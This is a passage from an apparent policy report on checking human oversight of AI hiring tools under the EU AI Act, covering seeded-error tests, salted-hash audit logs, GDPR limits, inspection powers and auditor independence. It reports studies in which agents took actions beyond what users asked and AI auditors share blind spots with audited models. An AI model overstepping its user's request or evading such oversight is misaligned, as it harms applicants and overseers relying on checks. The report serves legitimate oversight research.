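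The experiment closest to the hiring case comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers, in the job version, or decided how much of a loan to repay, in the loan version. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had done.

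One group decided without AI. A second received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic AI, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

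Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their override rate would have made them look very independent, yet the AI's bias still affected their choices. Some overrides also followed participants' own preferences about gender and nationality. The setting was artificial, since participants saw only six characteristics per applicant and no real job was at stake, but the study gives strong reason not to treat frequent overrides as evidence of protection against discrimination.

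### Experiments on approving an agent's actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) in effect ran a seeded-error test on 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or blocked each action, a second relied on automatic review by a model, and a third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

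The 35 people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 245 excessive actions in this group, 148 went ahead, 133 of them with a person's approval. An auditor who only looked for human approval would therefore have found it for 90% of the excessive actions that went ahead. The group that decided on every action blocked about 20 percentage points more, which implies that roughly 40% still went ahead.

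Some participants may have approved the extra actions because they were happy with them, which would not be an oversight failure. But the test was easier than real life in one respect, because 39% of the actions were excessive and people tend to miss more when problems are rare.

Other research suggests that approval requests themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the user's files.

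A better-designed screen may help reviewers catch the system's errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a log with a screen that organised the same evidence around the consequences of the pending action. People who used the screen approved fewer unsafe actions, understood the situation better and decided faster, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

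Human oversight has also worked in some cases. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice and drivers who intervened when their autonomous car was getting into danger. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Because the results are mixed, the employer and the inspector have good reason to test a particular group of recruiters rather than assume they will or won't catch errors.

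### Testing for unfairness without an agreed right answer

Unfairness is harder to define than a clear error such as an unread degree certificate. Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection can also cover unfair outputs, once someone has chosen among the competing definitions of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whose definition should apply, because it is unclear whether the provider's choice binds the employer's reviewers.

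Testers can reduce the problem by using cases in which most standards agree. For example, they could take an application that meets every published criterion, change only the applicant's name, and switch the tool's recommendation from "invite" to "reject". Few people would defend that rejection. A recruiter who sees only the rejected version may be unable to tell that the name was the cause, but can still notice that the applicant meets all the criteria.

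The tester can also measure fairness over many decisions, as Gaudeul and colleagues did, without deciding who deserved each job. Suppose recruiters review 40 pairs of rejections. The two rejections in each pair differ only in the applicant's name and go to different recruiters. If the recruiters reverse 12 rejections of applicants with German names and 4 of applicants with Italian names, the review itself may be introducing bias, although with numbers this small, chance could explain part of the difference.

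The person who monitors scores across groups needs a different test. The tester could prepare a month of fictitious results in which the tool lowers one group's scores by a known amount, and see whether that person reports the problem.

None of this settles disputes about borderline cases, so test results should include the standard used and who chose it. Reviewers also need to know the standard, because otherwise a low score may reflect unclear instructions more than poor judgement. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

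### Rare errors and reviewers who recognise tests

If the tool makes one mistake per 1,000 recommendations, an employer would have to examine about 30,000 to find 30 natural errors. Seeding the sample with deliberate errors reduces this number but can overstate how well reviewers perform, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are more common. A recruiter who catches 90% of errors in a test where every fourth case is wrong may catch a far smaller share on an ordinary day.

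The best response is to seed errors permanently, as airports do. Unlike an annual exam, always seeding errors in 3% of cases makes the recruiter's test days the same as ordinary days, and it may also help the recruiter stay attentive.

Permanent seeding gives reviewers more chances to learn what a test looks like. Buser and colleagues found that detection rates at an airport rose over four years, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from better skills and how much from familiarity with the images. New test cases and sound decoys help reduce this problem, and comparing seeded errors with real mistakes that later come to light through complaints helps reveal it. If recruiters catch 95% of seeded errors but missed most of the mistakes that applicants successfully challenged, the seeded errors are probably too easy or too recognisable. However, successful complaints consist mostly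 of errors that reviewers missed, so they cannot be used alone to calculate how often reviewers catch errors.

An inspector could also test covertly by submitting invented applications through the employer's public website. This works only if the inspector knows of an input that the tool handles badly, such as a scanned certificate it cannot read. Otherwise the tool may get the application right, leaving no error for the recruiter to catch.

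### How firms could game the measures

Once a figure affects whether an employer passes an inspection, the employer has a reason to improve the figure without improving the review.

| Measure | Cheap way to improve it | Check that would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A quota that makes recruiters reverse 4% of recommendations | A second assessment of a sample of overrides |
| Review time | A "confirm" button that stays locked for two minutes | Records of which documents the recruiter opened, and a seeded-error test |
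| Hit rate | Reversing almost everything | The false-alarm rate |
| d′ | Easy errors, or extra staff on test days | Errors chosen by an outsider, and a comparison with ordinary days |

The last row is the most difficult, because a high d′ is real evidence of skill under test conditions. An inspector can use the ordinary log to compare review times during and after the test, without knowing which of the ordinary recommendations were wrong. If recruiters spend three minutes per application during the test week and 20 seconds in the following month, the test does not describe their normal work.

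The employer should not choose the errors alone, since it could pick ones it knows its recruiters will catch. An outside auditor could draw them from a pool that several employers contribute to and that the provider updates with newly discovered faults. The provider also benefits from easy errors, because good results make its tool look easy to oversee. The auditor should therefore add some errors that neither the provider nor the employer has seen.

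## Privacy, secrecy and cost limits on record-keeping

The records of a single rejection may show applicant 212's score, the missing certificate, how long recruiter R-17 looked at each page, and whether R-17 caught a seeded error the week before. Each item helps an inspector but also reveals something about the applicant or the recruiter. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in the text hosted by ETO AGORA, applies EU data protection law to personal data that firms process under the Act. The duty to keep logs therefore does not let an employer record whatever it likes or keep the records forever.

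### Erasing an applicant from a permanent record

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to collect no more personal data than it needs and to erase the data once the purpose and any legal retention period have ended. Applicants can ask for earlier erasure, but Article 17(3) lets the employer refuse while it is legally required to keep the data or needs them for a legal claim. Public blockchains, however, keep data indefinitely and have no ordinary way to delete them.

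The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) strongly discourage storing personal data on a chain as plain text. Under the guidelines, a firm can't excuse breaking the GDPR by claiming that compliance is technically impossible, and it may keep personal data for the lifetime of the chain only if it can justify doing so. The EDPB says the data should stay off the chain. If something has to go on it, the EDPB prefers a form that only proves the data existed, such as a keyed hash.

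Publishing a plain hash of a log entry may not keep the entry secret, because people can guess the contents and check whether the hash matches. Suppose an employer publishes the hash of each entry, and an entry consists of the applicant's name, the date, the time to the second, the score and the word "invited" or "rejected". A neighbour knows that Anna Weber applied and on which day the employer decided. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, and there are 101 possible scores and two outcomes, which makes about 5.8 million possible entries. A laptop that computes a million hashes per second can try them all in six seconds. The entry whose hash matches a published one reveals Weber's score and whether the employer rejected her.

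The software can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random string that it keeps secret, to the entry before hashing. With a 128-bit salt, the neighbour would have to try about 10³⁸ salts for each possible entry. A keyed hash works similarly, with a secret key in place of the salt. To erase Weber's data, the employer deletes the entry and its salt. Nobody should then be able to link the hash that remains on the chain to her, provided, according to the EDPB, that the salt has not leaked and nobody has broken the hash function. Until the employer deletes the salt, the hash counts as personal data.

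Two details matter for a log. Each entry needs its own salt or key, because deleting a shared one would make every other entry unverifiable too. The chain should also link the salted hashes, not the entries themselves:

s_i = H(salt_i || entry_i)

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || s_i)

The employer can then delete entry 212 and its salt but keep s_212, so the rest of the chain still verifies. Salts are useful even if nothing goes on a blockchain. In a Merkle tree, the proof for applicant 211 may include the hash of applicant 212's entry, and without a salt, applicant 211 could try to guess that entry's contents from the hash.

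The guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. They present salted hashes as a safeguard, but also advise against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain because it is so difficult to erase or correct. They probably mean that a firm may use a salted hash if a blockchain is really necessary, but should look for another tool first. The EDPB also favours permissioned chains, where an authority decides who may take part, and accepts public ones only if public access serves a purpose of the processing. Some respondents to its consultation complained that this would ban public blockchains. The EDPB (2026) kept its preference because permissioned chains make it easier to allocate responsibility.

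This further weakens the case for using a blockchain with a hiring tool. An employer that has to carry out a data protection impact assessment must explain in it why a less intrusive method would not work, but a log with an outside witness probably would work. If the employer uses a blockchain anyway, it should keep the recruiter's personal signature off it, because a public key that identifies someone is also personal data.

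A manager could also misuse erasure to hide an embarrassing entry, by deleting it and its salt and saying that the applicant had asked for this. The chain would still verify. The log should therefore record the date of each deletion, the reason for it and who authorised it, but not the deleted content. Deletion on a fixed schedule is easier to defend than deletion by choice. It also helps inspectors notice suspicious exceptions, such as an entry deleted five months early, the day after a complaint.

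### The reviewer as a monitored worker

A log of human oversight also records the overseer's working day. R-17's record contains time on screen, overrides and errors. If the employer seeds errors as a permanent practice, it also contains a running score. A manager could use this record to decide on a bonus or a dismissal.

Under the GDPR, an employer that collects these data to check the oversight may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. Recruiters' consent does not solve the problem, because consent is valid only if a person can refuse without suffering for it, and few employees can. Article 88 of the GDPR also allows national laws and collective agreements to set more specific rules for employment. In Germany, for example, works councils have a right of co-determination over technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so an employer would have to negotiate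 with the works council before switching on a detailed review log. The AI Act's duty to inform workers about high-risk systems is weaker, since it does not require employers to consider workers' views.

An AI tool that analyses the log to infer from clicks how attentive recruiters are may itself be a high-risk system that needs its own log and overseer, because Annex III of the Act also lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A simple count of the seeded errors that recruiters catch would not raise this problem.

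Reporting results only by team avoids much of the intrusion. An inspector checking whether an employer's oversight works mostly needs the team's results, and recruiters who do not fear for their jobs have less reason to game the test. But the team must be large enough to hide individual results. If two recruiters reviewed 30 seeded errors each and caught 45 in total, one who knows she caught 28 can work out that her colleague caught 17.

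The argument for identifying individual reviewers is that a team average can hide one who does nothing. Suppose nine recruiters each catch 27 of 30 errors and a tenth catches none. The team still catches 243 of 300 errors, or 81%, even though the tenth recruiter's applicants had no effective oversight. Article 26 also requires the employer to assign competent people with the necessary authority, which nobody can check without knowing who those people are.

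It seems best to record each recruiter's actions but report results by team. The log would identify the recruiter only by a code, such as "R-17", and a separate table would link the code to a name. The table needs a witnessed hash of its own, or a manager could later assign R-17 to somebody else. An inspector could obtain the name when investigating a particular case. Inside the firm, an agreement with the works council could limit the use of individual scores to training, at least until there are enough test cases to judge one person fairly. The log should also record only what the inspector needs, such as which documents the recruiter opened and when. Webcam footage would add little, because a recruiter can look at an application without thinking about it.

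Applicants have a weaker claim than inspectors to learn an employee's name. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer wanted to know which employees had looked at their data. The Court of Justice held that customers can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but not which staff, unless they need the names to exercise their rights effectively and the employees' rights are taken into account.

### Trade secrets and what a witness sees

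A provider may object that detailed logs reveal how its tool scores people, or that a list of documents the tool misreads would help applicants trick it. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must secure that data and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

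Article 74(13), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives source code extra protection. To see it, an authority must give reasons, must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and must already have exhausted tests and documents or found them insufficient. These conditions should rarely obstruct an inspection of oversight, since a record of what R-17 saw and did contains no source code. Disputes are more likely over the hiring agent's prompts, which a provider may regard as a trade secret.

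A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours firms. It points out that the Act does not define "strictly necessary" and claims that firms can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. The first point is fair, and a firm could use the missing definition to delay an inspection. The second does not follow from the article, which binds the authorities but gives firms no right to withhold anything. The article also lists inspections among the interests that confidentiality must protect. It is not yet clear how authorities will apply the article to hiring tools.

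Part of this conflict disappears because an outside witness needs only the checkpoint, which contains the latest root hash and the number of entries. If the entries are salted, the witness cannot use these to recover an applicant, a score or a prompt. To check applicant 212's entry, an inspector needs its salt as well as the usual proof. The employer could also hash each field separately, so that it can disclose R-17's authority and the times but not the tool's explanation of the score.

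The number of entries reveals roughly how much a firm is hiring. A works council already knows this and an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, but with a public witness, competitors would learn it too.

### What the official cost estimates cover

The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the most detailed official cost figures, though it dates from before the EU adopted the AI Act. It estimates the yearly cost of five duties for an average AI system worth €170,000.

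| Duty | Cost per year | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | 86 hours of staff time |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | 37 hours of staff time; 5% of a data officer's post |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 113 hours of staff time |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 27 hours of staff time; 10% of a data scientist's post; €500 of software |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 79 hours of staff time; 5% of a data scientist's post; €5,000 of security testing |
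| Total | €29,277 | |

The total is about 17% of the system's value. CEPS (2021), a think tank involved in the study, stresses that the costs apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of all AI systems.

These cost figures are assumptions that the researchers discussed with companies, not measurements, and they omit most of what automatically generated evidence of oversight would cost. The study uses "record-keeping" to mean documents about training data, programming and how the system works, and it does not price logs of events during use. It mentions storage only as a possible extra cost, with a question mark and no amount.

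The oversight figure leaves out the time reviewers spend reviewing. At the study's rate of €32 an hour, spending three minutes on each of 300 rejections costs €480 a day. After 17 working days, the total exceeds the estimate for a year of oversight. Not all of this is an extra cost, because recruiters read applications before ranking tools existed, but the calculation suggests that careful review costs far more than recording it.

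Newer official figures add little. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts documentation and information duties at about €8,000 per system, which is the sum of two figures from the older study. The Commission admits in the document that it has no reliable cost evidence for several other measures. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission without naming a document. That range covers systems already subject to product-safety rules, so it does not apply to a hiring tool.

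Industry figures are much higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, of which more than €200,000 is for certification. Providers of hiring tools can generally assess their own compliance, so much of this cost may not apply to them. The cost of quality management systems is also disputed. Setting one up can cost hundreds of thousands of euros, but according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because they assumed most companies that make AI systems already have one. This seems least likely to be true of start-ups.

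None of these sources measures the cost of storing oversight logs, but a rough calculation suggests it is small. If the record of one rejection takes up 200 kilobytes, including a screenshot, then 300 rejections a day over 220 working days a year fill about 13 gigabytes. Storing that for a year at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month costs about €3. The main expense is the staff who run the system, answer access requests and investigate discrepancies, and none of the sources estimates that either.

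### Recording less

Much of this work is a fixed cost, so it burdens small firms most. In 2025, the Commission proposed relief for smaller firms, including simpler technical documentation and quality management, and estimated savings of €2,000 per system for small mid-caps. These simplifications do not reduce the duties to keep logs or assign competent reviewers.

Brömme proposes anchoring only high-impact events individually, to avoid cost, noise and privacy risks. These events include approvals, changes to access rights, policy exceptions and data transfers. This is a sensible way to limit what goes to the outside witness or blockchain. Using the same rule to decide what to record at all is riskier because, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes, no field reveals an event that nobody recorded.

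An employer that treated only overrides as important would lose its records of all confirmations, including the careless ones. If the employer instead sampled, keeping full records for a random 10% of rejections, an inspector could still study the recruiters' general practice, but nine out of ten applicants who complained would find no full record of their case.

In hiring, every rejection is a high-impact event for the applicant, and the records are small, so the employer should keep all of them. It should save effort on the agent's routine messages instead, by batching them and deleting them as soon as the legal minimum period ends. The employer should also set the rules for which events to record in advance and log any change to them, so that it cannot decide after a complaint that an event was unimportant.

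A small employer can afford this record-keeping. If it rejects 40 applicants a year, it has 40 records to keep and could email a hash of them to its accountant once a month. Testing the recruiter is harder, because with seeded errors in 3% of cases, the recruiter would encounter about one a year, too few to measure their skill. The provider, or an association of small firms, would have to offer a shared set of test cases that the recruiter could work through in an afternoon.

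## How a regulator could inspect the evidence

These records benefit applicants only if an authority can obtain them and knows how to check them. The AI Act gives authorities wide powers to obtain and check records but almost no guidance on how to check them.

### What an authority may demand

*Article 21*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider that receives a reasoned request to supply everything needed to show that its system meets the high-risk requirements. The provider must also give access to the automatic logs, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The article does not mention deployers, so an inspector cannot use it to get the hiring tool's logs if the employer keeps them.

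The European Commission's *Article 74* fills this gap by applying the Market Surveillance Regulation, a 2019 law on product checks, to AI systems and to all their operators, including deployers. In the consolidated text from the European Union (2024), the regulation gives authorities at least the power to:

- demand documents, data and information on compliance, in any format, and take copies;
- inspect without notice;
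- enter business premises to look for violations and obtain evidence;
- acquire samples of a product, including under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them.

Article 74 allows authorities to carry out the inspections and the sampling remotely. Member States may require a court's approval before an authority uses any of these powers.

An employer might object that the power to demand data covers the "product", while recruiter R-17's review times are data about an employee. This objection seems weak, because Article 26 obliges deployers to cooperate with authorities, and the 2019 regulation lets authorities use any information as evidence. It could still cause delay, and the employer could delete the logs in the meantime because it only has to keep them for six months.

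More than one authority may be responsible. The financial supervisor handles a bank's credit-scoring system, but probably not its hiring tool, because Article 74 limits the supervisor's role to systems directly connected with financial services. If a company builds a hiring agent on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the company, while a national authority supervises the employers that buy the agent. Under the European Union's 2026 amending law, the AI Office has up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request. An inspector should therefore secure the employer's logs before asking the AI Office for help.

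The powers also start before the duties. *Article 74* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as their starting date, but an authority cannot penalise an employer for poor oversight of a hiring tool until the duties apply in December 2027, when Article 21 also starts to apply.

### Who checks the tool before it goes on sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a hiring tool, nobody outside the provider has to take part. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover hiring, credit scoring and education, among other uses. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, and whether its design process and monitoring match that documentation.

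Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a Member State has designated to assess products. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, continues to monitor the quality management system afterwards.

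Article 43(2) does not provide for notified bodies to evaluate hiring systems, although *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes them as doing so. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring systems, but it would have to consider how well internal control protects people's rights and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Outside assessment would improve the evidence about the tool's design but reveal little about the employer's recruiters, who may not have been hired yet when the tool goes on sale. The first independent check of their work is likely to be an inspection.

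### How ready the authorities are

Member States had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, the amending law cited delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, without specifying which countries were late. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, by Buscemi and colleagues, attributes uneven readiness partly to a lack of concrete checks, so an authority that has been appointed may still not know what to look for.

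There is therefore little reason to assume that every country could carry out a technical inspection of a hiring tool in late 2026. The postponement gives countries another year, and the 2019 regulation helps smaller authorities somewhat by letting them use another country's evidence without further formalities. If an authority cannot get information held abroad, it can ask the authority there, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

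### Inspecting the hiring tool

Suppose that in April 2028 a rejected applicant complains that nobody read her application. The employer rejected about 6,000 people between January and March. An inspector could carry out most of the following hypothetical inspection with existing powers.

The employer's website states that "a recruiter reviews every rejection". The inspector first turns this into a testable claim: for every rejection letter sent between 1 January and 31 March, a recruiter with authority to reverse the decision opened the application and confirmed the rejection before the letter went out. The inspector writes this down before looking at the data, because otherwise the employer could redefine "review" to fit the log.

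Next, the inspector **obtains the log and its outside checkpoints**. The log comes from the employer, but the checkpoints should come directly from the works council, so that the employer cannot alter the log and supply checkpoints to match. If the works council has received a checkpoint every midnight, a mismatch also helps to locate the earliest altered entry. For example, if the checkpoint of 11 February matches and all the later ones fail, that entry dates from 12 February, but the mismatch does not show when someone altered it.

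The inspector then **reconciles the log with the applicant-tracking system**. The log contains 6,000 rejections and the tracking system 6,012. Nine of the 12 extra applicants had withdrawn, and a recruiter had closed their files by hand. The mail server shows that the other three received rejection letters, but the approval record, which is complete for the period, contains no approval for them. All three letters went out during a software failure on 9 February. The unapproved letters contradict the claim about every rejection and raise a question for the provider, whose tool sent them without waiting for the recruiter.

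The inspection should continue, because an inspector can learn little from three unapproved letters in 6,000 about how well recruiters reviewed the rest. A program can check all 6,000 entries for the right sequence of events, including whether the recruiter opened the application, but someone has to read a rejection to judge whether it made sense.

### What a sample of 300 cases can establish

The inspector uses the regulatory tags to find all the human decisions on applicants and draws 300 at random. Reading them takes 25 hours at five minutes each. The inspector looks for rejections whose recorded reason is plainly contradicted by the application, such as "no degree certificate" when the certificate is on page 4.

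Suppose there are none. If 1% of all rejections had this fault, the chance of drawing 300 without finding any would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The inspector can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. More generally, after n random cases without a fault, the upper bound p is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3 ÷ n. It is 0.99% for 300 cases and 9.5% for 30. If the inspector had found one fault in the 300, the bound would have been about 1.6%.

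A rate just under 1% could still mean almost 60 badly reasoned rejections among 6,000. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the inspector would have to read about 2,400 applications, which would take 200 hours. The result also applies only to the recruiters as a group. If ten recruiters contributed 30 cases each, the inspector could say only that each one's rate was probably below 9.5%.

The calculation assumes that the list of cases is complete. Suppose the tool also rejected 200 people through a job portal that neither the log nor the tracking system covers, and that all 200 rejections had the fault. The true rate would be above 3%, but the inspector could not detect this by sampling from the employer's list. The inspector therefore has to reconcile the records before sampling, and should include the job portal's records.

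The inspector, not the employer, must choose the cases. The inspector should also read a second set of suspicious cases, such as rejections that recruiters confirmed within ten seconds or despite a warning from the tool. Faults are more likely to turn up in this set, but the inspector should not use it to estimate how common they are. The second set should also include a few untagged events, because a decision with a missing tag would not appear in the random sample.

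### Tests, interviews and the verdict

The inspector **asks for the results of a seeded-error test**, because the records don't show how many of the tool's mistakes the recruiters would catch. The employer reports that its recruiters caught 28 of 30 errors, but it chose those errors itself. Under the 2019 regulation, authorities must take due account of test reports from accredited conformity assessment bodies, but this duty doesn't extend to an employer's own test.

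It is less clear whether the inspector can order a better test. The regulation's list of powers includes demanding existing data and testing samples of a product, but not testing a deployer's staff. National law may grant more powers, since the list is a minimum. An authority that has found a violation can require corrective action, which could reasonably include a test with errors chosen by an outsider. Before then, the inspector may have to persuade the employer to agree to a test, and if the employer refuses, its claim to catch errors remains unproven.

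**Interviews with the recruiters** can provide information missing from the logs. Verma and colleagues note that external audits may legally require interviews to gather evidence, and the 2019 regulation accepts statements as evidence. The inspector should speak to recruiters without their manager and ask mainly for facts, such as when they last reversed a rejection, what happened afterwards, and whether anyone sets a daily target. Asking for a demonstration is often even better. If the inspector asks R-17 to stop a test letter and R-17 cannot find the button, the record showing that R-17 has permission to stop letters is weak evidence of oversight.

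Recruiters may say what their employer wants to hear, but the inspector can partly check their answers against the log. If R-17 says that every application is read in full, but the software recorded only the first page being opened in most cases, the inspector should ask about the difference. It may have an innocent explanation, such as the use of printed copies.

The inspector can then **give a verdict on each claim** separately.

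| Claim | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter confirmed every rejection before the letter went out | Three letters without approval on 9 February | Contradicted |
| Recruiters were able to reverse rejections | Permission records, interviews, and a successful trial reversal by each recruiter | Supported |
| Fewer than 1% of rejections rest on a reason that the application contradicts | No such case in 300 random records | Supported with 95% confidence, if the list is complete |
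| Recruiters catch most of the tool's mistakes | 28 of 30 errors that the employer selected | Undecidable without a better test |

A single verdict of "compliant" or "non-compliant" would hide these differences. It would also be harder to defend, because the 2019 regulation requires an authority to state the exact grounds for any measure. The authority must normally give the firm at least ten working days to respond before taking the measure.

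The authority could then require the provider to make the tool hold letters during a software failure. If the authority formally decides that the tool itself does not comply, authorities in other Member States must presume the same unless their own investigation shows otherwise. One employer's logs could therefore affect the sale of the tool across the EU.

### Grading the auditor's independence

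An inspection is only as credible as the people and software that carry it out. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. One scale measures how well the evidence resists alteration, and a log with an outside witness gets a 2 on it. The other two concern the auditor.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the auditor shares with the audited AI system |
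|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model family and version, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor has an independent route to the data |

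An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose the employer's compliance team (1 for control) checks a witnessed log (2) with an AI auditor built on the same model as the hiring tool (0 for technology). The audit gets a 0. If a public inspector checks the same log by hand, without going through the employer's software, control and technology both get a 3, but the audit gets a 2 because of the log. If the provider refuses to disclose which model its tool uses, an AI auditor can get at most a 1 for technology.

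Ghanem and Al-Bander give assessment by a notified body under Article 43 a 3 for control. But the provider chooses the notified body and normally pays it, so a 2 would fit their own definitions better.

The scale for technology is the most original part of the proposal. An AI auditor built on the hiring tool's model may misread the same scanned certificates, and adding more such auditors does not help much. For n auditors whose mistakes have a correlation of ρ with one another, Ghanem and Al-Bander give the number of independent auditors they are worth as

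n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten auditors count as ten independent ones if ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1. At ρ = 0.5, two auditors count as 1.33 independent ones, ten as 1.82 and a hundred as 1.98, and the total never exceeds two however many are added.

This concerns the reliability of the auditors' average judgement, and a third auditor may still catch what two others missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models in which each auditor misses 10% of faults, with a correlation of about 0.44 between any two auditors. In the first, no auditor can detect some of the faults, so nine auditors together still miss 4.6%. In the second, faults differ gradually in difficulty, and nine auditors together miss only 0.9%. Correlations between pairs of auditors cannot show which model is right, but tests with at least three auditors could.

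The paper also estimates that a conventional internal audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the audited agent missed and that leave a trace in an ordinary log. Readers could easily misuse this figure, which comes from a model with assumed inputs, not from a measurement. The model assumes that when an AI auditor from the same family as the audited agent misses a fault, 90% of the time the miss has a cause that the two share. Under that assumption, the auditor catches 9.9% of the faults. The model also assumes that the internal team reports 60% of what the auditor catches, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%. Other plausible inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model leaves out any faults that the human team would find by itself.

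Using the lowest grade as the overall grade also discards information. In the same model, an audit by an internal team with different technology and very secure evidence (grades 1, 3 and 3) gets a lower overall grade than an audit with a 2 on every scale, but does better in the worst case. An audit report should therefore state all three grades.

### AI systems that read compliance documents

Authorities with few staff will be tempted to let AI systems do some of the reading. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge the documents a provider might submit. The researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Each excerpt concerned one article of the AI Act, such as Article 12 or 14, and the researchers steered two thirds of them towards a violation. Three people with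 legal training and ten models from 2024 and 2025 rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an agreement of 0.863 with the median expert rating, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was within one point of that rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, rated compliance higher than the experts in 54.2% of cases and lower in only 1.7%. An authority that used such a model to choose which firms to inspect would miss many that it should visit. Another model, GPT-4o, became less lenient when told to be harsh, but its ratings matched the experts' less well overall. Current models are much stronger than those tested and may do better.

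The experts also disagreed with one another. On a different measure, their agreement was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. For one credit-scoring system, two experts gave a 5 and the third gave a 1. A model's rating could match the median in such a case and still be legally wrong.

A bigger limitation for oversight is that the models read only documents, and a provider can describe a stop button well even if it does not work. These systems therefore seem useful for sorting files and finding missing information, but not for deciding whether recruiters oversee a tool effectively. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems produce evidence, but they require a named person to sign the audit opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

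AI developers face a similar problem. In a report on research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. The report lists methods for verifying it among the most important research needs.

### Continuous reports or inspection on request

The AI Act mostly relies on inspection on request. The hiring tool could instead report to the authority automatically every day. The authority would then have its own copy of the records before anyone complained, and would still have it if the employer deleted its logs after six months. It could also notice when an employer's recruiters had stopped reversing anything.

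But if 10,000 employers each sent 300 rejection records a day, the authority would receive three million. It would need AI systems to read them, and it would hold personal data on a vast number of applicants who never complained. Employers would also learn which figures trigger an inspection and could adjust them. The reports would still come from the employer's own software, so they could still contain false entries.

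It would be better for the tool to send the authority only a checkpoint and three counts each day: rejections proposed, confirmed and reversed. The checkpoint would prevent the employer from rewriting the log unnoticed, and the counts would help the authority decide where to inspect. The applications and the recruiters' records would stay with the employer until an inspector asked for them. Daily reporting would probably need new legislation, because Article 21 covers access to logs after a reasoned request and Article 74 limits remote access to what authorities need for their tasks.

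### The tachograph as a precedent

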